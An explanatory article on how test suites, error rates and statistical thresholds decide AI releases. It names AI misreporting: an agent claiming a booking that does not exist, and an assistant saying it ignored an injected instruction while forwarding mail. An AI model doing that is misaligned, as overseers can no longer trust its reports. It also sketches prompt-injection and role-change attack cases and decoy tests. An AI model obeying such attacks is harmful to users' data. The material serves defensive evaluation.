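# Coverage, error rates and pass thresholds for automated test suites in AI release decisions

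## How a release gate turns test runs into a decision

A release gate is a point in the development of an AI system at which test results determine whether the developer releases a new version, holds it for review or rejects it. Software companies used such gates long before language models existed, with tests that expected one correct output for each input. A chatbot or an AI agent (a model that also takes actions, such as running code or sending email) may respond differently to the same request each time, so its developers run hundreds or thousands of tests and calculate rates from the results. They compare those rates with limits, the results of earlier versions, or both. Developers sometimes decide against a release. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over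 safety concerns* (2026).

### From a planned case to a decision

The target is the system under test, either a bare model or a product built around one. The developer begins with a suite, a collection of cases that each have an input and a criterion for success. An attack case tests whether the target can be made to do something it should not. If the target is an email assistant, one attack case might be an inbox message with a buried instruction to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. The attack works if the assistant forwards the mail. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the malicious instruction comes from material the target reads, not from the user.

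The harness is the software that runs the cases. For this case, it starts a clean copy of the mail system, plants the message, asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, and records every reply and action. A judge then labels the record according to whether the attack succeeded or the target resisted. The judge can be a few lines of code, a language model with written instructions, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, if the assistant writes that it ignored a suspicious instruction but has forwarded the mail, a judge that reads only the reply will record a pass.

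Once the cases have run, the harness computes metrics from the labels, and a person or a script compares each metric with its threshold, the value it must reach or stay below for the gate to open. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a fully scripted gate. Whenever a programmer merges new code into a marketing-analytics assistant, the pipeline runs a bank of test questions, computes five metrics and issues one of three verdicts. It issues PROMOTE if every metric meets its threshold and ROLLBACK if any metric falls below 70% of its threshold. The safety threshold is a 95% pass rate, so a safety pass rate below 66.5% triggers ROLLBACK. Any other result brings HOLD, and engineers review the build by hand.

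Other gates leave more of the decision to people. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three layers of tests for the same assistant. Only one runs as the automatic gate, and the other two produce reports for whoever makes the release decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the decision to release GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, was even less automated. The post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no pass mark. The decision also rested on expert-led assessments, tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, and monitoring that can stop it when it does not.

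### Attack suites and task suites

A pass means the target resisted the attack in an attack suite, or completed the task in a task suite. Anthropic divides task suites into capability suites and regression suites. A capability suite holds tasks the agent still struggles with and should start at a low pass rate. A regression suite holds tasks the agent could already do and should stay near 100%, so any drop signals that something is broken.

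If a developer runs only attack cases, a target that refuses everything will pass all of them. Anthropic's engineers faced the reverse problem when they built web search into Claude. Tests that covered only queries where the model should search would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything, so the team also wrote queries that the model should answer from memory.

A high score on a task suite can count against release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI used that result as part of its evidence for placing the model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release.

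Faults also tend to lower scores on task suites but raise them on attack suites. When a task suite breaks, the agent can't complete the work, the score drops, and somebody investigates. Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task before the agent when a frontier model passes 0% of many attempts. When an attack suite breaks, the malicious email, for example, may never reach the inbox. The assistant then forwards nothing, and a judge that doesn't check whether the email arrived records another attack resisted. People have little reason to check the logs of a good result. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, guards against this error by counting a run without a score as neither a refusal nor a successful decision to do nothing.

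### The metrics

A hypothetical developer plans 1,000 attack cases for a new version. In 60 of them, the test apparatus fails and produces no valid score. Of the 940 cases the judge scores, the target resists the attack in 922 and fails to in 18. The threshold is a 97% pass rate.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | acceptable results (for attack cases, attacks resisted) ÷ scored cases | 922 / 940 = 98.1% |
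| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacks that the judge labels successful ÷ scored attack cases | 18 / 940 = 1.9% |
| Harness error rate | planned cases without a valid score because the apparatus failed ÷ planned cases | 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% |
| Scored fraction | scored cases ÷ planned cases | 940 / 1,000 = 94.0% |
| Coverage of a stated list | items on the list that the suite exercised ÷ all items on the list | depends on the list |
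| Change from baseline | new pass rate − earlier pass rate | needs an earlier result |

The reported pass rate is 98.1%, the threshold is 97%, and the gate opens.

Pass rate and ASR add up to 100% here because every scored attack gets one of two labels. Harness error rate and scored fraction add up to 100% only if harness errors cause every missing score. If a developer stops a run early, the cases left unscored as a result count toward neither figure.

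The definition of a harness error needs a rule for separating failures of the apparatus from failures of the target. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts an error only where the harness fails before the agent can attempt the task, so an agent that runs out of time has failed the task. The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s test harness, generally marks an answer wrong if the target gives it in an unreadable format, but leaves the case unscored if the unreadable output came from the model acting as judge. The second case is a harness error under the definition in the table because the judge is part of the apparatus.

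An error rate of 6% is well within the range of real test runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench coding-agent benchmark, excludes roughly 27% of trials as infrastructure failures such as sandbox crashes and setup timeouts. *From Evidence to Action* reports 11 unscored episodes out of 2,073 in its additional experiments, or about 0.5%.

In that study, "coverage" is the share of episodes that were scored, which was 99.47%. Maiorano's "evidence coverage" is the share of answers needing a source that carried one. A security team may well use "coverage" to mean the share of known attack categories for which it has a test. A coverage figure is therefore usable only if readers know what it is a share of, such as attack categories, the target's tools or planned cases. If all 1,000 cases in the example were variations on one prompt injection, the suite would have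 covered 94% of its planned cases but only one attack category.

The baseline is the earlier result that the developer compares with the new one. It can change how a result that passes the threshold should be interpreted. If the previous version resisted 99.5% of the same attacks, the new version still clears the 97% threshold, but its attack success rate is nearly four times as high (1.9% against 0.5%). Two versions with identical pass rates can also fail on entirely different attacks. *AgentDevel* (2026) compares the current version and the candidate case by case, so the decision-maker can see which cases went from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

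### What 98.1% leaves out

The pass rate here leaves out the 60 missing cases, though developers disagree about whether to exclude such cases or count them as failures. If the missing cases were scattered at random over the suite, leaving them out might do little harm. But if they all needed a browser that kept crashing, the gate opened with no evidence about attacks through the browser, and the pass rate would still be 98.1%.

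The 18 successful attacks could also be concentrated in one category. If the suite contained 20 attempts to steal passwords and 18 of them worked, the average would still be 98.1%. The average also counts an attack that extracts a rude joke the same as one that empties an inbox.

The example gives each attack one attempt, but a real attacker can try again. If the model had an independent 98.1% chance of resisting each attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would get through about a quarter of the time, compared with 1.9% for a single attempt. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are neither independent nor equally hard, but the size of the gap explains why some suites report success over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document on the model's safety testing, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks. On 1,810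 prompt-injection attacks, Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A reader would also need to know which setup was tested. Gray Swan attacked a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that monitor for misuse in the finished product. Both choices are sensible, but a pass rate from one setup does not apply to the other.

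Finally, 18 is the number of successes the judge counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two functions. The judge, *J*, takes the prompt and the target's response and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The other function, *s*, returns the correct answer according to the criteria the developer actually cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke company policy. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average of *J*, but the release decision is about *s*, which developers generally cannot observe while the tests run.

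### A weak target and a weak test

A weak target does harmful things under the attacks that matter, and a weak test misses this because its attacks are outdated, never reach the target, or succeed without the judge flagging them. A score of 98.1% can come from a target that withstands difficult attacks or from a fragile one that faces only attacks most models learned to refuse a year ago. Both can produce the same counts of 922 and 18, so the developer needs evidence from outside the score to tell them apart.

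*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a high success rate produced by a faulty test. The benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests and then checks whether the database ended in the correct state. To determine that state, its scoring function resets the database and replays a reference solution in it, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which does not read the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each run after the session had ended, so it read the reference solution's database and compared the correct answer with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything could pass the database check. The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions against a clean database.

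Faulty tests can also make a strong model look weak. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, which marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed that and other faults and the team ran the model in a less restrictive setup. Such faults can remain uncorrected after the release decision. OpenAI misconfigured its original runs of Astra on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and corrected the results 19 days after the system card came out.

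Whether any model fails a test suite is one clue to its strength. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection suites because recent models pass nearly everything in them. Its current fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models that OpenAI instructed to break earlier GPT models, and those earlier models score lower on it. Their lower scores show that the attacks can work, but are weaker evidence about Astra because attacks fitted to one model may miss the next model's flaws. Half of the prompts also come from an attacker that OpenAI used to generate training data, which further weakens the evidence, though the other half come from an attacker it kept out of training.

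A more direct check is the planted-weakness test. The developer adds a known fault to a copy of the target (say, by switching off the filter that strips instructions out of incoming email) and runs the suite again. If the damaged copy also scores 98%, the suite can't detect that fault. Repeating this with many faults gives a mutation score, the fraction of planted faults that the suite detects. The score covers only the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

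Even a perfect record leaves some ambiguity. OpenAI put decoy targets into very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the test's own infrastructure instead of solving its task. Astra never attacked the decoys, but OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings, because the exercise covered two planted services under unusual conditions.

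### Three views of the gate

On the fixed-threshold view, which Maiorano's gate uses, the developer sets limits in advance and no version that misses one is released automatically. On the statistical view, the 940 scored cases are a sample of variable behaviour, and the gate should be a test on that sample. The test should allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", which *AgentAssay* (2026) reserves for when there are too few runs to support a pass or a fail. On the measurement view, for which Chouldechova and colleagues supply the main argument, the developer must first show that the attacks and the judge measure the relevant kind of safety, because a larger sample does not fix a measurement of the wrong thing.

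They part on five questions:

- Does high coverage of some list mean that the suite would catch a real weakness?
- What should a developer do with the cases that harness errors took away?
- How far can anyone rely on an automated judge's labels?
- When does a difference in pass rate between two versions reflect a change in the target?
- Where should the threshold sit, and on what grounds?

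## The case for blocking releases at fixed thresholds

Suppose an attack suite returns a pass rate of 94.6% the night before a launch. If nobody has set a threshold, the team has to decide whether that is good enough, and everyone involved has a reason to think it is. If the team set a threshold of 95% a month earlier, the version fails. Managers can still release it, but they have to lower the threshold or grant an exception, and either step can leave a record of who made the decision. The argument for a fixed threshold depends on people choosing more honestly before they know which version it will block, and it holds even if 95% isn't exactly right.

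GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a commitment of this kind. GitHub scans code for passwords and access keys left there by mistake, and a team wanted to use a language model to filter out false alarms. Because the model might also discard real credentials, the team decided in advance how far recall (the share of real credentials that the system still flags) could fall. A change that lowered recall further could not advance, no matter how many false alarms it removed. The team eventually cut false alarms by 95% on its test data while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't tell how strict it was.

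The team also recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration of every run. With these records and a fixed rule, anyone who repeats the comparison should reach the same verdict, unless the score is so close to the threshold that sampling error can change the outcome. Two human reviewers with the same records might well disagree.

A separate threshold for each metric also prevents a gain on one metric from offsetting a loss on another. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested this with planted weaknesses in a system that sorts support tickets. The harness combines its metrics into a weighted score, but a version that breaks policy rules (for example, by asking a customer for a password) fails whatever its score. One sabotaged prompt skewed how the model routed tickets. On customer-support tickets, it raised routing accuracy by 7 percentage points and workflow success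 by 3, and made the system slightly faster. But policy compliance fell from 96.7% to 88.3%, so the harness rejected that version.

The rest of that experiment is weaker evidence. Another sabotaged prompt left out key safety constraints, and compliance fell to zero, which almost any threshold would catch. The skewed prompt also failed on IT tickets, but it lost only 2 points of compliance and 3 of workflow success, a difference of one or two tickets out of 60 that could easily be chance. An ordinary revision of the prompt lowered average compliance on customer-support tickets from 97.3% to 89.0%, about as much as the skewed prompt had. Maiorano lists gate verdicts only for the sabotaged prompts, so it's unclear whether the gate would have stopped the revision too.

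Teams that configure their own gates can get round a threshold by switching the metric to report-only. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate design for systems that answer questions from a document store. The design has a fixed list of critical findings, including leaked personal data, exposed secrets and prompt injections, that block a release even if the metric is set to report-only. It also doesn't allow a pass when evidence is missing. Each refusal goes to a human reviewer with a machine-readable reason, so a gate with fixed rules can still leave the final decision to a person.

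Written limits also let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model gives novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds specified security measures and deployment controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 25% on whether it would halt development when its safeguards fell short. Because Amazon's commitment was in writing, the graders could see that the company had promised not to deploy such a model but had not promised to stop developing it, and that the wording left unclear whether "deploy" included internal use.

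An audit of this kind can't make up for a badly chosen limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that companies had defined their release limits by what a model can do rather than by the risk it poses. A company could comply fully with such a limit without anyone having estimated the risk.

### Five thresholds for one assistant

Maiorano's gate for a marketing-analytics assistant shows how the approach works over a longer period. The assistant consists of eight specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists the gate's five thresholds and the critical lines, at 70% of a threshold, that separate HOLD from ROLLBACK.

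| Metric | What it measures | Threshold | Critical line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Questions that the assistant answers usefully and without a functional fault | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | Research conversations in which the assistant keeps track of earlier turns | at least 90% | 63% | 100% throughout |
| P95 latency | Time within which 95% of responses arrive | under 15 s | not specified | 8.0–14.6 s |
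| Safety pass rate | Attacks and harmful requests that the assistant handles acceptably | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers needing a source that carry one | at least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

Maiorano based the thresholds on trial runs before the study. Task success was normally 92–95% in those runs, and testers tended to give up on responses that took longer than 15 seconds. For evidence coverage, Maiorano expected at least 80% of the claims that need a source to have one. The threshold for context preservation is strict because deterministic code handles it, so any drop suggests that somebody has broken the code.

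The published rule is specific enough for readers to find a mistake in it. The pseudocode in the appendix treats higher values as better for every metric, including latency, so it would hold or reject any version with a latency under 15 seconds. All 38 runs were under 15 seconds, so it would have promoted none of them. The recorded decisions show that the working gate handles latency correctly, but a team that copied the pseudocode would reproduce the mistake.

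### Thirty-eight runs and two rejections

The study lasted four weeks and covered 38 runs over more than 20 internal releases. The runs took place in a staging environment, an internal copy of the system that customers don't use. The main question bank grew from 59 to 133 cases, though a few runs used smaller sets. It included questions from real internal use, multi-step tasks, questions designed to make the assistant invent product features, and attacks. In one attack, the assistant is told that it is now a database administrator and asked for the key to the customer database.

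The median run took just under seven minutes, and each additional question added about six seconds. This supports the claim that such gates are fast, since a team can wait seven minutes on every merge.

The gate issued 36 PROMOTE verdicts, two ROLLBACK verdicts and no HOLD verdicts. It rejected the first two runs because in each the assistant gave sources for only half of the answers that needed them. Task success was 100% in both runs, and the other three metrics also met their thresholds.

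Maiorano then ran an ablation, recalculating all 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. The gate would have promoted both rejected builds if it had left out evidence coverage, or if it had used only task success and latency. Removing the safety metric changed no decisions.

The ablation shows that the citation metric detected something the other four missed. It can't show that the full gate catches every severe failure, because Maiorano defines a severe failure as one the full gate rejects, so the full gate scores perfectly by definition. The same problem affects the finding that no promoted build triggered a rollback in later runs, since the same gate approved the builds and evaluated the later runs.

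Maiorano also takes the ablation as confirmation that the critical line is in the right place, but the ablation only removed the metric and did not test other values for the line. The only evidence-coverage scores in the study were 50%, 86%, 90% and 100%, so with the threshold at 80%, a critical line at 55%, 65% or 75% would have produced the same 38 verdicts.

Despite its name, evidence coverage does not measure how much the suite tests, since a suite with ten questions could score 100%. It also does not establish that a cited source supports the answer. Maiorano acknowledges that a system could game the citation check, and proposes tracking source identifiers and auditing doubtful answers. The more serious limitation for attack suites is that the gate in the study stopped versions only for missing citations, and never because an attack succeeded.

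Maiorano acknowledges that the study has a narrow base. It covers one system for four weeks, the team that built the system wrote the questions, and one author both designed the gate and analysed the results. Maiorano claims that the gate worked in this setting and explicitly does not claim that it beats other methods.

### Whether people agreed with the gate

Maiorano sampled 60 cases to check the gate's labels, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people who were not authors of the project and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the responses without seeing the gate's labels. The judge model accepted a response only if it addressed the question, contained no fabrication and stayed within safe bounds. The judge model and the gate compared as follows.

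| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passed | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| Gate failed | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 60 |

They agreed on 38 of 60 cases, or 63.3%. That sounds moderately good, but two assessors who both accept most responses will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The gate accepted 40 of the 60 cases and the judge 44, so by chance they would both accept 48.9% of cases (40/60 × 44/60) and both reject 8.9% (20/60 × 16/60), for a total chance agreement of 57.8%. Observed agreement was 63.3%, so kappa is (0.633 − 0.578) ÷ (1 − 0.578), or 0.13.

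Neither human evaluator agreed with the gate much more than the judge did; their kappas with it were 0.17 and 0.00. The published figures imply that the second evaluator accepted 36 of the 40 cases the gate had passed and 18 of the 20 it had failed. Both are 90%, so the gate's label did not help predict this evaluator's verdict. The two evaluators had a kappa of 0.36 with each other, which is only fair agreement, so they don't provide a firm standard either.

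Maiorano reads the low kappa as a sign that the gate and the judge detect different faults. The gate failed 20 cases, 16 because they took too long and four because of routing or metric-extraction faults. The judge sees only the text, so it can't detect that a response took 20 seconds. It accepted nine of the slow responses and all four of the others. Maiorano's explanation is convincing for these 13 of the 22 disagreements.

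The other nine disagreements are harder to excuse. The gate passed these responses, but the judge rejected them because they were cut off, invented product features, deflected a specific question with a stock answer or used the wrong language. The gate is partly meant to prevent such errors, and the question bank includes traps for invented features. Maiorano treats these cases as further evidence that a gate needs several kinds of check. That may be true, but this gate missed them despite having five metrics. If a high kappa would have shown that the gate agreed with the judge, and a low one shows that it complements the judge, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the gate.

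### What can pass

The threshold for task success is 12 to 15 points below the level Maiorano observed before the study. In the last run, the assistant failed two of 133 questions, but a later version could fail 26 and still meet the 80% threshold. Maiorano set this margin so that the team could add features and harder questions without setting off false alarms. However, the gate would also promote a version that had become much worse, unless somebody compared it with the previous one.

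Latency followed a similar pattern, although the change was smaller. It rose over the study, reaching 14.6 seconds in run 36, but the gate issued the same verdict as it had at 8 seconds. Maiorano attributes the rise to a larger and more complex question bank. A PROMOTE verdict does not show that the next small increase may block a release.

A version that passes only 67% of its safety tests gets HOLD rather than ROLLBACK, because the critical threshold is 66.5%. Yet it has mishandled a third of the attacks and harmful requests. Maiorano describes the 95% pass threshold as near-zero tolerance and would raise it to 99% for clinical use, but reserves ROLLBACK for fundamentally broken subsystems. Engineers are supposed to sort out less severe failures by hand.

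HOLD prevents automatic release, so this is a reasonable division of labour if the engineers are free to say no. But the main argument for fixed thresholds was that people under launch pressure shouldn't make this decision case by case, and between 66.5% and 95% they still do. No run received a HOLD verdict, so the study offers no evidence about how the reviewers would behave. A rule like the one in *AGO AI Quality Gate* leaves less room for averaging, since a single leaked secret blocks the release.

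Maiorano never states the number of safety cases, so it is also unclear how much evidence supports a safety pass rate above 95%. All nine runs of the 59-question suite had a safety pass rate of 97%. If Maiorano rounded to whole percentages, as the table suggests, each run had either one failure among 29 to 39 safety cases or two failures among 58 or 59, which would mean that nearly every question counted as a safety case. With any of these totals, one more failure would have taken the rate below 95% and changed the safety result from a pass to a HOLD.

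The safety score also changed only when the number of questions did. It was 97% in all nine runs with 86 questions, 98% in all four with 88 and 96% in all eight with 106, even though the team was changing the assistant throughout. Maiorano calls the metric a stable baseline. The same cases may have failed every time, in which case the 95% threshold let the gate promote seven runs of the original suite with a known safety failure in each. Or the safety check may respond mainly to how the system routes a request and miss changes in what the assistant writes. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

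With so few cases, a safety verdict can depend on whether the assistant happens to resist one attack on a given day. *AgentAssay* sends inconclusive results to manual review.

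## The case for treating the gate as a statistical test

Suppose a suite has 20 attack cases and the gate requires a 95% pass rate, so a version must resist at least 19 attacks. A version that resists attacks of this kind only 90% of the time ought to fail. If the cases are independent, its chance of getting through is the chance of resisting all 20 plus the chance of resisting exactly 19:

- all 20: 0.9²⁰ = 12.2%
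- exactly 19: 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 = 27.0%
- total: 39.2%

The factor of 20 is there because any one of the 20 cases could be the one that fails. The gate can also wrongly reject a version, since one with a true pass rate of 97% has a 12% chance of missing the threshold.

In the statistical view, the pass rate is an estimate of a true rate, so the gate needs a stated probability for each kind of mistake and for the "inconclusive" verdict. More cases help a great deal. With 200 cases and the same threshold, a version with a true pass rate of 90% gets through 0.8% of the time.

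Rerunning the suite makes things worse. If the team may run it up to three times and keep the best result, the 90% version is stopped only when all three runs fail. The probability of that is 0.608³, or 22.5%, so the version gets through 77.5% of the time. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally rerun a test they suspect is flaky and rarely rerun one that passed.

The 77% figure is correct only if each run is independent of the others. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, most models answer right-or-wrong items nearly the same way each time. If exactly the same attacks worked in every run, the figure would stay at 39%. Most real suites probably fall between these two figures.

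*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, uses repeats to make the gate stricter. A case passes only if the agent succeeds in all *k* repeats, with *k* between 3 and 5, and for safety rules every case must pass. With 20 safety cases and three repeats of each, a version needs 60 successes in a row. The version with a true success rate of 90% would pass 0.2% of the time, but a version with a true rate of 99% would pass only 55% of the time.

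### PASS, FAIL and INCONCLUSIVE

*AgentAssay* works out a three-verdict gate in detail. It is a technical report from March 2026 by one independent researcher, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, who also released the software. The software runs an agent *n* times on a scenario and calculates the share of runs that pass, p̂. It then puts a confidence interval around p̂, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. The method is the Wilson interval:

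(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The verdict is PASS if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, FAIL if it all lies below, and INCONCLUSIVE if the threshold falls inside it. At a threshold of 95%, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Passes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9–97.2% | INCONCLUSIVE |
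| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% | INCONCLUSIVE |
| 73 of 73 | 100% | 95.0–100% | PASS |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1–93.4% | FAIL |

The hypothetical developer's system resisted 922 of 940 attacks, which cleared a 97% threshold, but under this rule the verdict would be INCONCLUSIVE because the interval starts at 96.99%. One more resisted attack would have made it a PASS. The third verdict therefore still leaves a sharp cutoff, but moves it to a point where a version near it is less likely to be a bad one.

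### Detecting a drop

Developers often care less about an absolute limit than about whether the new version is worse than the last. For this comparison, the developer chooses three numbers:

- α, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has got worse, often 5%;
- β, the chance of missing a real regression, often 10%;
- δ, the smallest drop worth detecting, such as 10 percentage points.

Bhardwaj's rule uses a *p*-value, the probability of a drop at least as large as the one observed if the new version were no worse. The verdict is FAIL if the *p*-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ. It is PASS if the *p*-value is α or higher and there were enough runs to detect a drop of δ with probability 1 − β. In all other cases, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

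The report puts the cost of catching a 10-point drop at about 100 runs per scenario, and at 109 in a worked example that starts from a 90% pass rate. The figure looks too low. When both versions' rates are estimates, the report's own formula for comparing them gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 214 runs per version.

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to α = 5% and β = 10%. The bracket adds the variances of the two pass rates. Counting the uncertainty of only one version, with a pass rate midway between 90% and 80%, gives about 109, so the worked example appears to treat the old version's rate as exactly known. If a team ran each version 100 times, it would detect the drop a little under two-thirds of the time, not 90%. (Running both versions on the same cases and comparing them pair by pair can bring the number down.)

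Requiring the observed drop to be at least δ also makes the rule miss drops it is meant to catch. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than 10 about half the time, however many runs the team does, so the rule returns FAIL only about half the time, not the at least 90% claimed in the report. Most of the remaining cases come out as INCONCLUSIVE and go to a person, so the release stays blocked. Still, a team that wants to block 10-point drops automatically should set δ lower than 10.

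### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance is wasteful when the answer becomes obvious early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running score and stops when the score crosses one of two lines. To decide between a true pass rate of 90% and one of 80%, the test asks after every run how much likelier the result was under 80%:

- a pass adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.118;
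- a failure adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = +0.693;
- the test returns PASS if the score falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25;
- the test returns FAIL if the score rises to ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = +2.89.

One failure cancels about six passes. Twenty straight passes end the test with a PASS, and five straight failures end it with a FAIL. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj lists 52 for the sound agent, which is close, but 34 for the regressed one, which doesn't follow from the formulas. Sequential testing roughly halves the number of runs here. The test compares the agent with a fixed figure of 90%, so this reduction doesn't carry over directly to a comparison with a baseline that is itself an estimate.

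### From verdicts to a release decision

The gate combines the verdicts from a suite's many scenarios. If any scenario returns FAIL, the suite fails. If there are no FAILs but at least one INCONCLUSIVE, the suite is inconclusive. The gate deploys the version if the suite passes and coverage (a combined score for how much of the agent's behaviour the tests exercised) reaches a set minimum. It blocks the version if the suite fails, and sends it to manual review in all other cases.

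With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a sound version would trigger at least one false alarm 92% of the time. *AgentAssay* uses a standard remedy, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which holds the smallest *p*-value to a limit of α ÷ 50, the next to α ÷ 49, and so on. This keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole suite at 5%, but at the strictest limit, catching a 10-point drop takes about 478 runs per version instead of 214.

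The published algorithm also combines incompatible methods by stopping each scenario early with Wald's test and then calculating a regression verdict from an ordinary *p*-value. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary *p*-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the stopping point depends on the data. A team that stops early should use the sequential test's own verdict.

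The recommended number of runs is also too small. For everyday pipelines, Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 runs per scenario to catch drops of 15 points or more. If the pass rate starts at 90%, 30 runs of each version would catch a 15-point drop a little under half the time. The rule for PASS requires a 90% chance of catching it, so a team that applied the rule literally would send even a sound version to manual review.

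### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested the software on five models, from Microsoft's small Phi-4 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227. The main comparison used four of the models to compare several testing methods with a baseline of 100 runs per check.

| Method | Mean runs | Reported power |
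|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Wald's sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored records | 0 | 94% |

The 78% saving is the drop from 100 runs to 22. Every model passed every scenario, and the standard deviation of the number of runs was zero. When nothing fails, the score in Wald's test moves by the same amount after each run, so it always crosses the PASS line on the same run. The experiment therefore shows the saving only for a flawless agent on easy tasks. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs, as the average of 54 in the worked example suggests.

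The claim about detection power is more misleading. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. Bhardwaj writes that fingerprinting achieves 86% power "where pass/fail testing has 0%", but no pass rate fell in the experiment, so pass/fail testing should have raised no alarms.

A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. The software compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the usual test for a difference in means to several measurements at once. This could be useful for catching an agent that still passes but has started taking twice as many steps. But a change in style isn't a regression. The results table also gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the 86% power means little, because a test that always raised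 the alarm would have 100% power.

The report also gives varying figures for power, with 79%, 80% and 86% for fingerprinting and 94% and 98% for the full system. Experiments with deliberately planted regressions would show whether the gate catches bad versions, but Bhardwaj says these are still in preparation.

The full system's saving of 100% comes from analysing records of earlier runs. Earlier records cannot show how a new version behaves, and according to the report's own theory section, a candidate needs fresh runs. Storing the old version's results can still save half the work.

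### Which cases the interval describes

None of these calculations establishes what the pass rate measures. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

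If the same two attacks in a suite of 20 succeed every time and the other 18 always fail, the target's pass rate on that suite is exactly 90%, with no uncertainty. But if the 20 attacks are a sample from a larger family, the pass rate for the family could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Running each attack ten times gives 180 passes out of 200. Applying the Wilson formula to those numbers would give an interval of 85% to 93%, which is much too narrow for the family because there are still only 20 different attacks.

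Two sources of variance explain why. For *n* cases with *m* runs each, the variance of the average pass rate over the wider family is

between-case variance ÷ n + within-case variance ÷ (n × m).

More runs per case reduce only the term that contains *m*. Suppose the true rate is 90%, with a between-case variance of 0.06 and a within-case variance of 0.03. A single run of 100 cases has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Running the same 100 cases ten times each lowers it to 2.5 points, while using those 1,000 runs on 1,000 different cases lowers it to 0.9.

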